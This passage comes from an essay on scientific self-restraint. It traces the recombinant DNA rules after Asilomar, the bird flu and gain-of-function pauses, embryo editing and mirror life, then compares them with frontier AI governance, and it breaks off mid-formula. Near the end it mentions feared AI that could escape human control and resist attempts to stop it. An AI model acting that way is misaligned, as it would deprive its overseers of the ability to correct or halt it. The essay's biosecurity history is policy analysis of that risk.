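The biological levels applied to *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that does not normally settle in the human gut. EK1 meant the ordinary strain with approved plasmids or phages. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacterium or the DNA that carried the foreign gene, for example by making a strain that needed nutrients rarely found in nature or one that bile would kill. Laboratory tests had to show that no more than about one in 100 million bacteria would preserve the foreign DNA outside special laboratory conditions.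 EK3 meant an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals or people. By January 1977 NIH had certified several EK2 systems, but nobody had submitted an EK3 system.

The volume of an experiment mattered too, because more bacteria could survive a larger spill. A dense culture holds about a billion bacteria per millilitre. If someone spilled one millilitre of an EK2 strain, about 10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ = 10 bacteria might survive. If someone spilled 10 litres, about 100,000 might. NIH set a 10-litre limit on experiments with recombinant DNA known to make harmful products.

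NIH barred some experiments. Scientists could not use DNA from the most dangerous disease organisms or from cancer viruses of moderate risk, or deliberately clone genes for very powerful toxins such as botulinum. They could not make plant diseases more severe, or spread drug resistance to microbes that did not acquire it naturally if doing so might make a useful drug less effective. They could not release any organism containing recombinant DNA into the environment. British scientists wrote similar guidelines but did not bar any experiment outright.

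### How an experiment was classified

Suppose a biologist in 1976 wanted to find a particular chicken gene by putting pieces of chicken DNA into *E. coli*. The experiment was not on the list of barred experiments, so the biologist next had to check the DNA's source and purity.

The guidelines required P3 and EK2 for a "shotgun" experiment, in which the biologist cut up all the chicken's DNA and inserted a mixture of the pieces into bacteria. This was riskier because some bacteria might receive a gene that nobody knew about. DNA from warm-blooded animals caused particular concern because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people.

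If the biologist first purified the wanted piece to 99 percent and had evidence that it contained no harmful genes, either level could drop by one step, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. After a shotgun experiment, the biologist could isolate the bacteria that carried the gene and study them thoroughly. If the evidence showed no harmful genes, later work with those bacteria needed only P2 and EK1.

| DNA to be put into *E. coli* | Containment required |
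|---|---|
| Mixed pieces from most plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Mixed pieces from frogs and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 and EK2 |
| Mixed pieces from birds | P3 and EK2 |
| Mixed pieces from monkeys, apes or humans | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
| DNA from permitted animal viruses | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

The National Cancer Institute classed SV40 as low risk, so the guidelines would have allowed an experiment like the one Berg had postponed. But because no EK3 system existed yet, the experiment would have needed one of the country's few P4 laboratories. The same was true of permitted experiments with DNA from monkeys, apes and humans, so biologists without a P4 laboratory could not do any of this work.

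### Why scientists complied

In 1974 the field was small enough for personal reputation to matter. Its leading researchers met several times a year, reviewed one another's work and depended on one another for enzymes, viruses and plasmids. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page response promising to stop his Type 1 experiments. At least one commercial supplier shipped enzymes with a notice that buyers were not to use them for the experiments Berg's committee wanted deferred.

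Boyer and Cohen, who had developed the method, joined the request for restraint even though they had more to gain from using it than almost anyone. The National Academy endorsed the request, and *Science*, *Nature* and the Academy's own journal published it, so researchers in other countries saw it quickly. The letter asked rivals to stop too, so a scientist who complied was less likely to lose a discovery to a competitor.

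Funding had little influence in the United States at first, because NIH had not yet made the rules a condition of its grants. Britain acted sooner. Two people had died there in 1973 after smallpox escaped from a London laboratory, and the Medical Research Council, the main public funder, effectively banned the experiments soon after the letter appeared.

Once NIH had guidelines, it enforced them mainly through funding. Scientists applying for grants had to assess the hazards and describe their precautions, and a committee at their institution had to certify the facilities. NIH's reviewers then checked the application. The guidelines also recommended that scientists describe their containment in published papers, where rivals could see it. Other federal agencies adopted the same rules. The guidelines were not law, but an agency could enforce them on anyone who received federal money (Congressional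 Research Service, 1982).

Many biologists also feared what would happen if they did not regulate themselves. At Asilomar, some worried that the government would ban the research unless scientists took the hazards seriously. Lederberg feared instead that the plasmid group's detailed rules would become legislation. Both fears could push people towards agreement, but the first favored stricter rules and the second looser ones.

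Reputation, reciprocity and the promise of an early review probably explain the 1974 moratorium better than money or law. Federal funding and the threat of legislation mattered more once scientists had to follow the rules for years and pay for safer laboratories.

### Pressure from Cambridge and Congress

The lawyers at Asilomar had predicted that the public would want a say. In the summer of 1976, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned that Harvard planned a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research. Mayor Alfred Vellucci led the opposition. On 7 July, two weeks after NIH issued its guidelines, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a "good faith" moratorium on work that needed P3 or P4 laboratories, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*.

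The council also asked for a board to study the question. The city manager appointed residents with no experience of the research, including a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business. In a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976), he said he had rejected the idea of filling the board with supporters, opponents and some neutral citizens. The board heard at least 35 people over 75 hours and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. Its members agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's.

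The council adopted almost all of their recommendations in February 1977, and even Vellucci voted in favour. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that the city would not allow experiments that needed containment above P3 and EK2, and that a new five-member committee would oversee the work. Accounts differ on whether the city's original moratorium was three months or six. The Economist's *One city’s concern* put the total delay at seven months, about as long as the scientists' own moratorium.

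The residents could easily have ended the research in the city, but they mostly endorsed rules that scientists had already drafted. The NIH guidelines probably helped, because the board could add to them instead of starting from nothing. The city then made the guidelines legally binding, which NIH could not do. Several other towns, New York State and Maryland also passed laws based on them.

Congress came close to doing the same nationally. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies recommended extending the guidelines to private industry by law. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills that year and heard more than 100 witnesses, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. None of the bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Peterson attributes this partly to disagreements in Congress and partly to lobbying by scientists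 who wanted NIH to stay in charge. Fear of legislation had encouraged scientists to write the rules in the first place.

### How NIH relaxed the rules

At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a dangerous germ. Before loosening the rules, NIH published proposed changes that September, sought comments, held further scientific meetings and a public hearing, and published a second proposal in July 1978.

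The revision of December 1978 lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted the least hazardous ones. NIH also gave outsiders a larger role. It enlarged its advisory committee to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each institution's safety committee now had to include at least two outside members who represented the surrounding community.

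NIH also created a regular way to change the guidelines. Anyone could propose a revision, which NIH published for comment before the advisory committee debated it in public. NIH made changes about every three months, and by August 1982 it had exempted many more experiments and lowered the requirements for most of the rest.

This process gave scientists a realistic chance of removing precautions later, so in 1976 they could accept some that might prove excessive. But a committee that made small changes every few months could also weaken the rules gradually without anyone deciding to abandon them. The pace of relaxation alone cannot show whether NIH was learning that the work was safe or giving way to researchers who wanted fewer restrictions.

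### Why companies followed the rules

A company that took no federal money did not have to follow the NIH guidelines unless a state or local law required it. Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference* that laboratories outside NIH's control nevertheless followed them voluntarily. In January 1980 NIH added a section to the guidelines that let companies register experiments and ask for advice while protecting their trade secrets. Talbot writes that 51 companies had registered their safety committees by 1983.

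Companies also asked NIH for permission to grow some recombinant organisms in volumes above 10 litres, as its 1978 rules required grant holders to do. NIH approved large-scale production of human insulin, growth hormone and other proteins. These requests are stronger evidence of compliance than registering a committee, because a company had to reveal its plans and wait for a decision.

The companies had practical reasons to follow the NIH guidelines. Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed the guidelines. A company that ignored them could spend years on a medicine and then be unable to sell it. Following them could also help a company defend itself in court after an accident, and gave Congress and local councils less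 reason to act. *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980) reported that the Cambridge council revived its review board in November 1980 to consider rules for commercial manufacturing.

Still, the evidence comes mainly from companies that chose to register or ask for approval. A company that ignored the guidelines would not appear in NIH's count. The FDA's condition also applied only to products that needed its approval, so companies making industrial chemicals or fuels had much less reason to comply.

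## Whether recombinant DNA proves that early restraint works

The Asilomar conference became a model for governing other technologies. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) lists synthetic biology, geoengineering, human gene editing and AI among them. But people still disagree about what the conference achieved. At a fiftieth-anniversary meeting in February 2025, the historian Luis Campos described rival accounts of it. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports that some people remember it as responsible self-governance, some as a needless disruption of good science, and some as an elitist attempt to escape regulation.

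The admirers' argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Biologists foresaw a danger before it had hurt anyone.
2. They paused the experiments that worried them most and wrote rules that other scientists followed.
3. No disaster followed.
4. So early self-governance works.

### Rules that nothing tested

Grace concludes that the hazards the conference was meant to prevent were almost non-existent. Biologists later learned that DNA often moves between species in nature, so the hybrids they made in the lab were less novel than they had seemed. If the experiments were harmless, the absence of a disaster doesn't show that the rules worked.

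Suppose there was a 5 percent chance that the experiments would cause a disaster unless the rules prevented it. With useless rules, the chance of no disaster would be 95 percent. With rules that prevent nine disasters in ten, it would be 99.5 percent. Someone who began by thinking the rules equally likely to be good or useless would then see no disaster, and should now put the chance that they were good at:

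0.995 / (0.995 + 0.95) = 0.51

So the absence of a disaster is almost no evidence about the rules.

Later evidence showed that the weakened strains of *E. coli* that biologists bred as a safety precaution were hardier than their designers believed. Grace also points out that the value of containment depends on what escapes. If organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve the rate, the procedures halve the harm from a germ that causes stomach aches, but if the first escape would destroy civilization, they delay that by about a month.

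Defenders can reply that a small chance of a very large harm justifies precautions, and that the biologists who called for them did not necessarily expect a disaster. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors in 1975 should have known the work was safe. The precautions also improved laboratory safety, which was useful whether or not recombinant DNA was dangerous. Scientists from other fields were rushing into the work, and the way they handled bacteria shocked experienced microbiologists. Berg thinks better laboratory safety was one of Asilomar's most important results.

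This is a good defence of the decision to be careful, but it does not show that the rules would have contained a dangerous organism. The history gives much stronger evidence that scientists can persuade their colleagues to hold back.

### Before harm, but after demonstration

The moratorium of July 1974 came before anyone had been hurt and eight years before the first recombinant DNA medicine, but a year after Boyer and Cohen had shown that the method worked. Only Berg's own decision in 1971 came before that demonstration.

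Grace found no sign that anyone had predicted such efficient methods years in advance. David Baltimore, one of the conference's organizers, told her that he knew of no such prediction and would probably have heard of one. He also recalled that the participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away, because they were busy enough with what was already possible.

The biologists had an easier task than Szilard did in 1935 because they could name particular experiments that any of them could do with equipment they already had. Szilard had to ask physicists to keep quiet about a reaction that most of them thought impossible.

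Acting only after a technology first works leaves very little time to prevent harm if that first success is a weapon, or an organism that nobody can recall once it escapes. A defender of the recombinant DNA example might say that acting before harm is all that matters. That is reasonable when the first success is harmless, as it was when a few bacteria in a California laboratory copied a plasmid.

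### The Soviet weapons programme

The organizers left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. Berg and Baltimore think the conference succeeded largely because it kept to scientific questions. Governments also seemed to have mostly solved the problem of biological weapons, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Countries had begun signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it took effect a month after the conference. One working group still warned of military uses and recommended a treaty to ban them.

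The Soviet Union signed the convention and broke it. In the early 1970s the molecular biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov helped persuade the Soviet leadership that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. In 1974, the year of the moratorium, the government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that secretly developed such weapons. Western governments learned how large it was only after two of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek, defected in 1989 and 1992.

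Soviet scientists worked on strains of plague and anthrax that could resist several antibiotics. Berg's committee had asked the world's scientists not to give bacteria resistance they did not already have. In 1997 researchers at a former Biopreparat institute reported that they had put genes from a related bacterium into anthrax, and that the new strain could infect hamsters given the standard Russian vaccine.

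So the moratorium that everyone is said to have observed covered only research done in the open. The claim that no disaster followed also needs qualifying. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Scientists who later sequenced the strain found no sign of genetic engineering, so this was not the kind of accident the Asilomar rules addressed. But nobody outside the Soviet Union could check how its laboratories contained their engineered strains. Nobody is known to have used one as a weapon, but that cannot be credited to the American guidelines.

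A broader agenda would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme. The Soviet government had started it before the conference and was willing to violate a treaty. Baltimore thinks natural germs still make better weapons than engineered ones, and that worry about recombinant DNA probably drew attention away from natural germs.

### Self-interest and public control

Many of the biologists wanted to keep outsiders from regulating their work, which gave them reason both to write rules and to look more united than they were. One working group disagreed with the conference's recommendations, and the organizers refused to publish its view at length alongside the recommendations. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, suspected the organizers feared that visible disagreement would lead outsiders to take control. Cohen and Boyer later complained of an atmosphere so unpleasant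 that some participants were afraid to say what they thought or vote as they wished.

Berg, Watson and Singer noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe but accepted that other people's might not be. Pollack, whose telephone call had started the debate, admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake.

A group can partly correct this bias. If ten biologists each have an experiment and all ten judge every experiment, each one has one lenient judge and nine stricter ones, so a common rule may be stricter than anyone would choose for their own work. But judging as a group does not cancel out a bias that all the judges share, and nearly everyone who voted at Asilomar wanted recombinant DNA research to continue.

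Blue and Hogan object mainly on democratic grounds, citing the scholar Ben Hurlbut, who argues that the public should help decide what technologies are for, instead of leaving this to people who stand to profit from them. When experts define the problem first, the public and regulators can only react. In the organizers' defence, Berg thought that letting journalists attend kept the meeting from looking secretive, and that scientists won public trust by raising the danger themselves. The self-interested motive also did not make the rules lax, since NIH's guidelines were stricter than the conference had asked for. Residents of Cambridge endorsed most of them even after hearing from critics.

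Many of the original organizers attended a follow-up meeting in 2000, where participants concluded that the model no longer suited biotechnology. By then opinion had become polarized, and the dispute over genetically modified food had shown that assurances about containment did not settle the public's other objections. Commercial interests had also made it harder to trust scientists to govern themselves.

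The 2025 meeting tried to correct these faults. More than 300 people took part, including social scientists, regulators, artists and 60 younger researchers, and the programme covered biological weapons. Over the next three months the participants drafted 27 separate "entreaties" rather than a common statement, and each entreaty needed the support of only a tenth of them. Broader participation made the discussion more representative, but it also made it harder to reach an enforceable decision.

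One example discussed there showed that some precautions achieve little without enforcement. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, had excluded the sequences of viruses known to infect people. Within a month of the model's publication, a user had added those sequences back and posted the altered model online.

### The bird flu pauses

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made a version of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Natural H5N1 rarely spread from person to person, but it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. A US advisory board asked both groups to leave important details out of their papers.

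On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would pause such experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year, then resumed work in countries whose governments had agreed to it. By then the board had changed its mind, and journals had published both papers.

The researchers kept their promise, but they had never offered to give up the work. They said they wanted time to explain its benefits and their safety measures. They stopped after a demonstration, as the biologists of 1974 had, but by then they had already made the organisms that caused the alarm, which the earlier biologists had not.

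The US government imposed a longer pause in October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax. The pause stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments, meaning those that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. NIH later exempted some of the halted projects. The government ended the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for such research. By early 2019, officials had approved new work by both Fouchier and Kawaoka. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function experiments.

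Both pauses held where the people announcing them controlled the laboratories or the funding, but neither settled whether the experiments were worth the risk. After 1975, biologists could relax their rules because they learned that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless. Flu researchers had no comparable way to show that an altered virus would be safe in people, because deliberately infecting people to find out would be unethical.

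### The first edited babies

Human genetic engineering, which Asilomar had left out, became practical with CRISPR, a method for cutting DNA at a chosen place. Berg helped organize a meeting in January 2015 on using it to edit human embryos. Blue and Hogan write that the organizers modelled the meeting on Asilomar but gave ethicists a larger part. In March, the participants published a statement strongly discouraging anyone from using edited embryos to start a pregnancy while society discussed the consequences. An international summit that December said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

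In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Chinese investigators found that he had raised his own money and deliberately avoided supervision. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, but none alerted the public. Baltimore, who chaired the summit where He presented his work, called the episode "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". A third child had been born by December 2019, when a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

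The 2015 statements may have discouraged many other scientists, but the signers had no means of stopping one who was determined to go ahead. This was another case of the unilateralist's curse. He Jiankui did not depend on the signers for money and could work without their knowledge. The courts punished him only after the births.

His experiment put the children at risk, but no one else was in danger of catching anything from them. A single breach would matter far more if it released an organism that could spread.

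### Mirror life

Mirror life is the clearest example of scientists trying to prevent something that nobody can yet make. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

A mirror bacterium might be very hard to stop. Immune systems, most antibiotics and the viruses that attack bacteria all depend on the shapes of molecules, so they might not work against it. It could still feed on substances that are identical to their mirror images, such as carbon dioxide. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) warns that mirror bacteria could cause life-threatening infections in people, animals and plants, with few treatments available at first, and could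 do lasting damage to ecosystems.

Scientists first raised the danger in 1992, but funders kept supporting the research. Ireland reports in *Danger in the mirror* (2026) that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a group that wanted to build mirror cells and "safely deploy" them. Chinese and European funders supported related projects.

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of the scientists had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. A 299-page report published alongside the article recommended that funders not support such research and that scientists pause it, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025).

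Several American funders have since said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life. The main British research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, and one of the entreaties from the 2025 Asilomar meeting opposed creating mirror life unless research showed convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. But by February 2026 no major scientific body had declared a moratorium. This disappointed Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity researcher in Britain, who thought a ban on trying to create mirror life was "a simple ask".

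Other scientists are less sure of the danger. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarizes a September 2025 workshop where participants disagreed about whether mirror cells could survive in nature and how immune systems would respond. Several said important evidence was missing, and one thought it was too early to choose how to reduce the risk. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, an article from April 2026, reports that some scientists doubt anyone could make a mirror organism soon.

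This is the Collingridge dilemma, but researchers may be able to learn about the danger without creating it. Computer simulations by Fady and a co-author suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. Fady wants laboratories to test next whether immune systems would recognize the bacteria, and they could begin with isolated mirror molecules. In the toy model of timing, such experiments would increase knowledge without much loss of freedom.

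### Where to draw the line

A ban on mirror organisms would sacrifice few benefits that chemists could not provide in other ways. Mirror molecules themselves could be used in longer-lasting medicines, because the body breaks them down more slowly, and chemists can already make some of them without living cells.

The hardest choice concerns the ribosome, the structure in a cell that builds proteins. A mirror ribosome would make mirror proteins much easier to produce. At the workshop, the biochemist Andrew Ellington said it might also provide a route to a mirror cell. Scientists might put it into a mixture of purified parts that could copy itself, then enclose the mixture in a membrane. Others thought many technical obstacles would remain. Fady would rather nobody made mirror ribosomes, but could accept their use outside cells if scientists agreed never to put them into living cells.

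Officials have not agreed on a limit. According to the United Nations University's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on Mirror Biology*, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers want governments to set policy well before mirror life is feasible. Gérard Escher, an adviser to the Geneva science-diplomacy foundation GESDA, argued in its *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) for a few clear, narrow prohibitions instead of a global framework covering every danger. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, found that many of the people she consulted thought it was too early to act. She asked what signs would show them that it was no longer too early.

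Mirror life still did not exist in November 2026. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that it could be created in 10 to 30 years. Its absence is not evidence that the campaign has worked, because nobody could have built it by now anyway. The better evidence is that some scientists abandoned their own plans and some funders changed what they would support. They did so before any demonstration, but nobody has yet had to give up an organism that they knew how to make.

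### When restraint held

| Technology | Had anyone done it when restraint began? | Main source of pressure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes, in simple forms | Colleagues, then funders | The pause held until rules replaced it |
| More contagious bird flu, 2012 | Yes | The researchers themselves | The pause held for a year, then work resumed |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | Yes | The US government's funding | The pause held for three years, then review replaced it |
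| Babies from edited embryos, 2015 | No | Scientists' public statements | He Jiankui broke the restraint in 2018 |
| Mirror life, from 2024 | No | Scientists' warnings and some funders | Nobody has created it, but nobody yet can |

Restraint held when those who could do the work needed something from those asking them to stop, such as money, materials or a good reputation, so it did not depend simply on how early it began. He Jiankui needed little from the scientists who had signed the statements, and the Soviet government paid its weapons scientists and kept their work secret.

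The successful pauses were also easier to accept because they covered only a few types of experiment, and scientists could expect to return to their work within months or a few years. Scientists would need another reason to accept a permanent ban, such as a different way to get the same benefits. Mirror life may offer one, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without making mirror bacteria.

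The size of a field and the money in it also matter. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a voluntary agreement like Asilomar's would be harder to reach now, because fields are larger and competition is more intense. Berg advised publicly funded scientists to find common cause with the public before commercial interests arrive. Few groups could attempt mirror life today, and no company depends on it, but that could change even if nobody decides to build mirror life. The UN's advisers, quoted in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), expect that continued progress could make it cheaper and simpler to create, so a wider range of people might try.

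## Where frontier AI resembles the two cases and where it does not

Frontier AI meets only some of the conditions under which restraint has held. It has few leading developers, as fission research did in 1939. But far more money depends on it than on either earlier technology at the same stage, and companies are already selling it to the public.

### What a comparison can show

Many of the 43 works that Hatz reviews use nuclear history without recommending that anyone copy nuclear policy. Some borrow concepts from it. Nuclear powers deter each other because each could destroy the other, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states could similarly deter a rival's bid for AI dominance if each could sabotage the other's AI systems. Others draw warnings from it, such as Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude from the failure of the Baruch Plan that rivals will not accept a proposal that locks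 in one country's lead. History can also widen the range of options people are willing to discuss. Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the idea of international control, partly because governments once took it seriously for nuclear energy.

Critics object that AI and nuclear weapons are too different to compare. A nuclear weapon is a physical object with one purpose, whereas AI is software that has many uses and would be hard for inspectors to detect. Governments ran the bomb projects, but private companies lead in AI. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, object more broadly to treating AI like older technologies, such as a product, a platform or infrastructure. They think this "analogy trap" produces overlapping and often contradictory rules.

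These are good reasons not to copy an institution, but they matter less when learning from a failure. If secrecy failed in the 1940s because colleagues passed on what they knew, it could fail in AI for the same reason, even though one technology is hardware and the other is software. Zaidi and Dafoe raise the harder problem that the atomic bomb is a single case with a possibly biased historical record. Adding recombinant DNA as a second case helps only a little, since people choose their examples knowing how they ended.

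### The conditions compared

| Condition | Atomic bomb | Recombinant DNA | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that could act alone | Two or three in early 1939, later five governments | Many university laboratories | Four leading companies, with others a few months behind |
| Common funder or gatekeeper | One main American journal, then governments | National research funders and a few journals | No common funder, but governments have some power over companies |
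| Physical bottleneck | Uranium and the plants to process it | Little, once suppliers sold the enzymes | Advanced chips for training, but almost nothing for copying weights |
| Commercial stakes | Small | Small until 1976 | Up to $828 billion of capital spending in one year |
| State rivalry | World war | Little in open research, but a secret Soviet programme | Competition between the United States and China |
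| Feared event | An explosion | The escape of a harmful bacterium | Many, from cyberattacks to AI that people cannot control |
| Agreement among experts | On a bomb's power, but not on whether anyone could build one soon | On a pause, but not on the size of the risk | On some dangers, but not on the most extreme |
| Can anyone take the result back? | No | Not once an organism has escaped | Yes for a closed model, no for an open-weight one |

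### Who could carry on alone

According to the newsletter Interconnects, only four companies are substantial providers of closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists the ten highest-scoring models on one index on 1 September. The top four were closed, and the next four were open-weight or due to become so. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) names Meta and four Chinese developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu) among those that have released weights.

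Four companies could meet in one room, but including other developers would make an agreement much more likely to fail. If each of the four independently had a 10 percent chance of breaking it, the chance that at least one would break it would be 34 percent. With five more developers with the same risk, it would be 61 percent.

The time leaders could gain by stopping depends on how far behind the others are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between January and May 2026.

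The gap may be larger for some dangerous skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open-weight model in October 2026 was six to seven months behind in cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting security flaws. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap for slightly older models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

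If the leading companies stopped and the others continued at the same pace, the others would probably match today's best public models within three to seven months. This could be an underestimate, because the leading companies may have stronger unreleased models. Some developers also train their models on answers from stronger ones, so they might slow down if the leaders stopped.

Szilard's 1939 plan would have needed to hold for only five months, because the war then closed the European journals. Companies that paused AI development would need a new law, a better way to test models, or some similar change before their rivals caught up. Ord drew a related lesson from the leaks at Los Alamos. He thinks AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build very powerful systems, because rivals would probably be close behind, leaving little time for it.

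Rivalry between states adds to this pressure. Stafford and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, find that a technology race is particularly dangerous when competitors are closely matched, and that safety research can increase the danger if it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. But rivals in AI know much more about each other than the Allies knew about Germany. Anyone can test a Chinese open-weight model and estimate how far behind it is, whereas the Americans spent heavily on the bomb without knowing that the German project had stalled.

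### Chips, uranium and weights

The United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade uranium ore by the end of the war. Ord notes that they could not have kept this control for long, because low-grade ore is abundant. Some researchers hope governments could control advanced chips in a similar way. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips offer more leverage than data or algorithms because they are physical and a few companies dominate their supply. Baker, who studied nuclear treaty verification, thinks countries could check compliance with an AI agreement if they concentrated on hardware and developed the methods in advance.

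Sastry and colleagues recognize that the comparison has limits. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. A country with a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium for each bomb, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them almost for free.

Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched frontier models' performance within a year. Governments that restrict chips may therefore slow the development of new frontier models, but they can do much less about a model whose weights are already public.

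AI has no common funder like the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which could enforce its DNA rules by making them a condition of its grants. Many biologists in the 1970s collaborated across universities. By contrast, most AI developers work for companies, which can use patents against competitors, according to Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*.

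A government can still control access to closed models. In 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for every customer within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. A company cannot recall an open-weight model this way, just as a laboratory cannot recall an escaped bacterium. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 but decided against it.

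### The money already committed

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, planned to invest up to $828 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres, chips and other infrastructure. Amazon's share was $220 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). The total is more than 2 percent of US GDP, although the companies spend some of it abroad and on other things. By Ord's figures, the American bomb programme used about 0.4 percent of GDP in 1944, its most expensive year.

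Fitzgerald (2026) found in *Follow the CAPEX* that the combined 2026 capital spending forecasts of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rose from just over $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion that autumn, but because of late deliveries rather than caution.

The companies have also committed money for many years ahead. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a Bloomberg count of future spending by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Alphabet's commitments had grown almost eightfold in a year, and some leases run for 30 years.

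This is entrenchment of the kind Collingridge described, but it does not tie companies to one kind of model. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge could do little except separate uranium, whereas a data centre can run a safe model as easily as a dangerous one. Scientists may therefore find it easier to change how a company trains and tests its models than to persuade it to build fewer data centres. But companies need income to pay for the data centres, which gives them a reason to release new models quickly.

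### Is AI before or after?

AI companies have already deployed their models to more than a billion people. But nobody has demonstrated the systems that people fear most, such as AI that could escape human control and resist attempts to stop it. Scientists can no longer act before AI in general is deployed, but they can still act before anyone builds those systems.

AI has had no equivalent of the Trinity test. Its abilities improve from one model to the next, and experts can disagree for years about whether a model has passed a dangerous threshold. Narrow dangers are easier to demonstrate. Browser developers often publish the code that fixes a security flaw before users receive the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had used such fixes to write working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Scientists who want a rule about this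 danger can point to a result that others can check, as the biologists of 1974 could point to particular plasmids.

Gradual demonstration helps scientists because they can collect evidence from weaker models before anyone builds a stronger one. The atomic scientists had only 21 days between Trinity and Hiroshima. But a series of small steps may never shock governments as Hiroshima did. Several works Hatz reviews contrast the response to Hiroshima with the lack of international agreement about AI's risks.

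A company that releases a better model also shows its competitors that they can reach the same level. Ord considers the equivalent fact about atomic bombs, that they were feasible, one of the project's most important secrets, because governments did not want to spend heavily on something that might fail.

Evidence from weaker models can also mislead. If a model cannot carry out a cyberattack, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what a more capable successor would do.

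Collingridge pictured people learning about a technology as it became entrenched. In AI, people learn in instalments, one with each model, and companies make new commitments in between. The toy model of timing can show the effect, again with invented numbers. Suppose each model teaches people a fifth of what they still don't know, and they keep 90 percent of their remaining freedom to change course each time. After *n* models, control is:

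*C*(*n*) = (1 − 0.8^*n*) × 0.9^*n*

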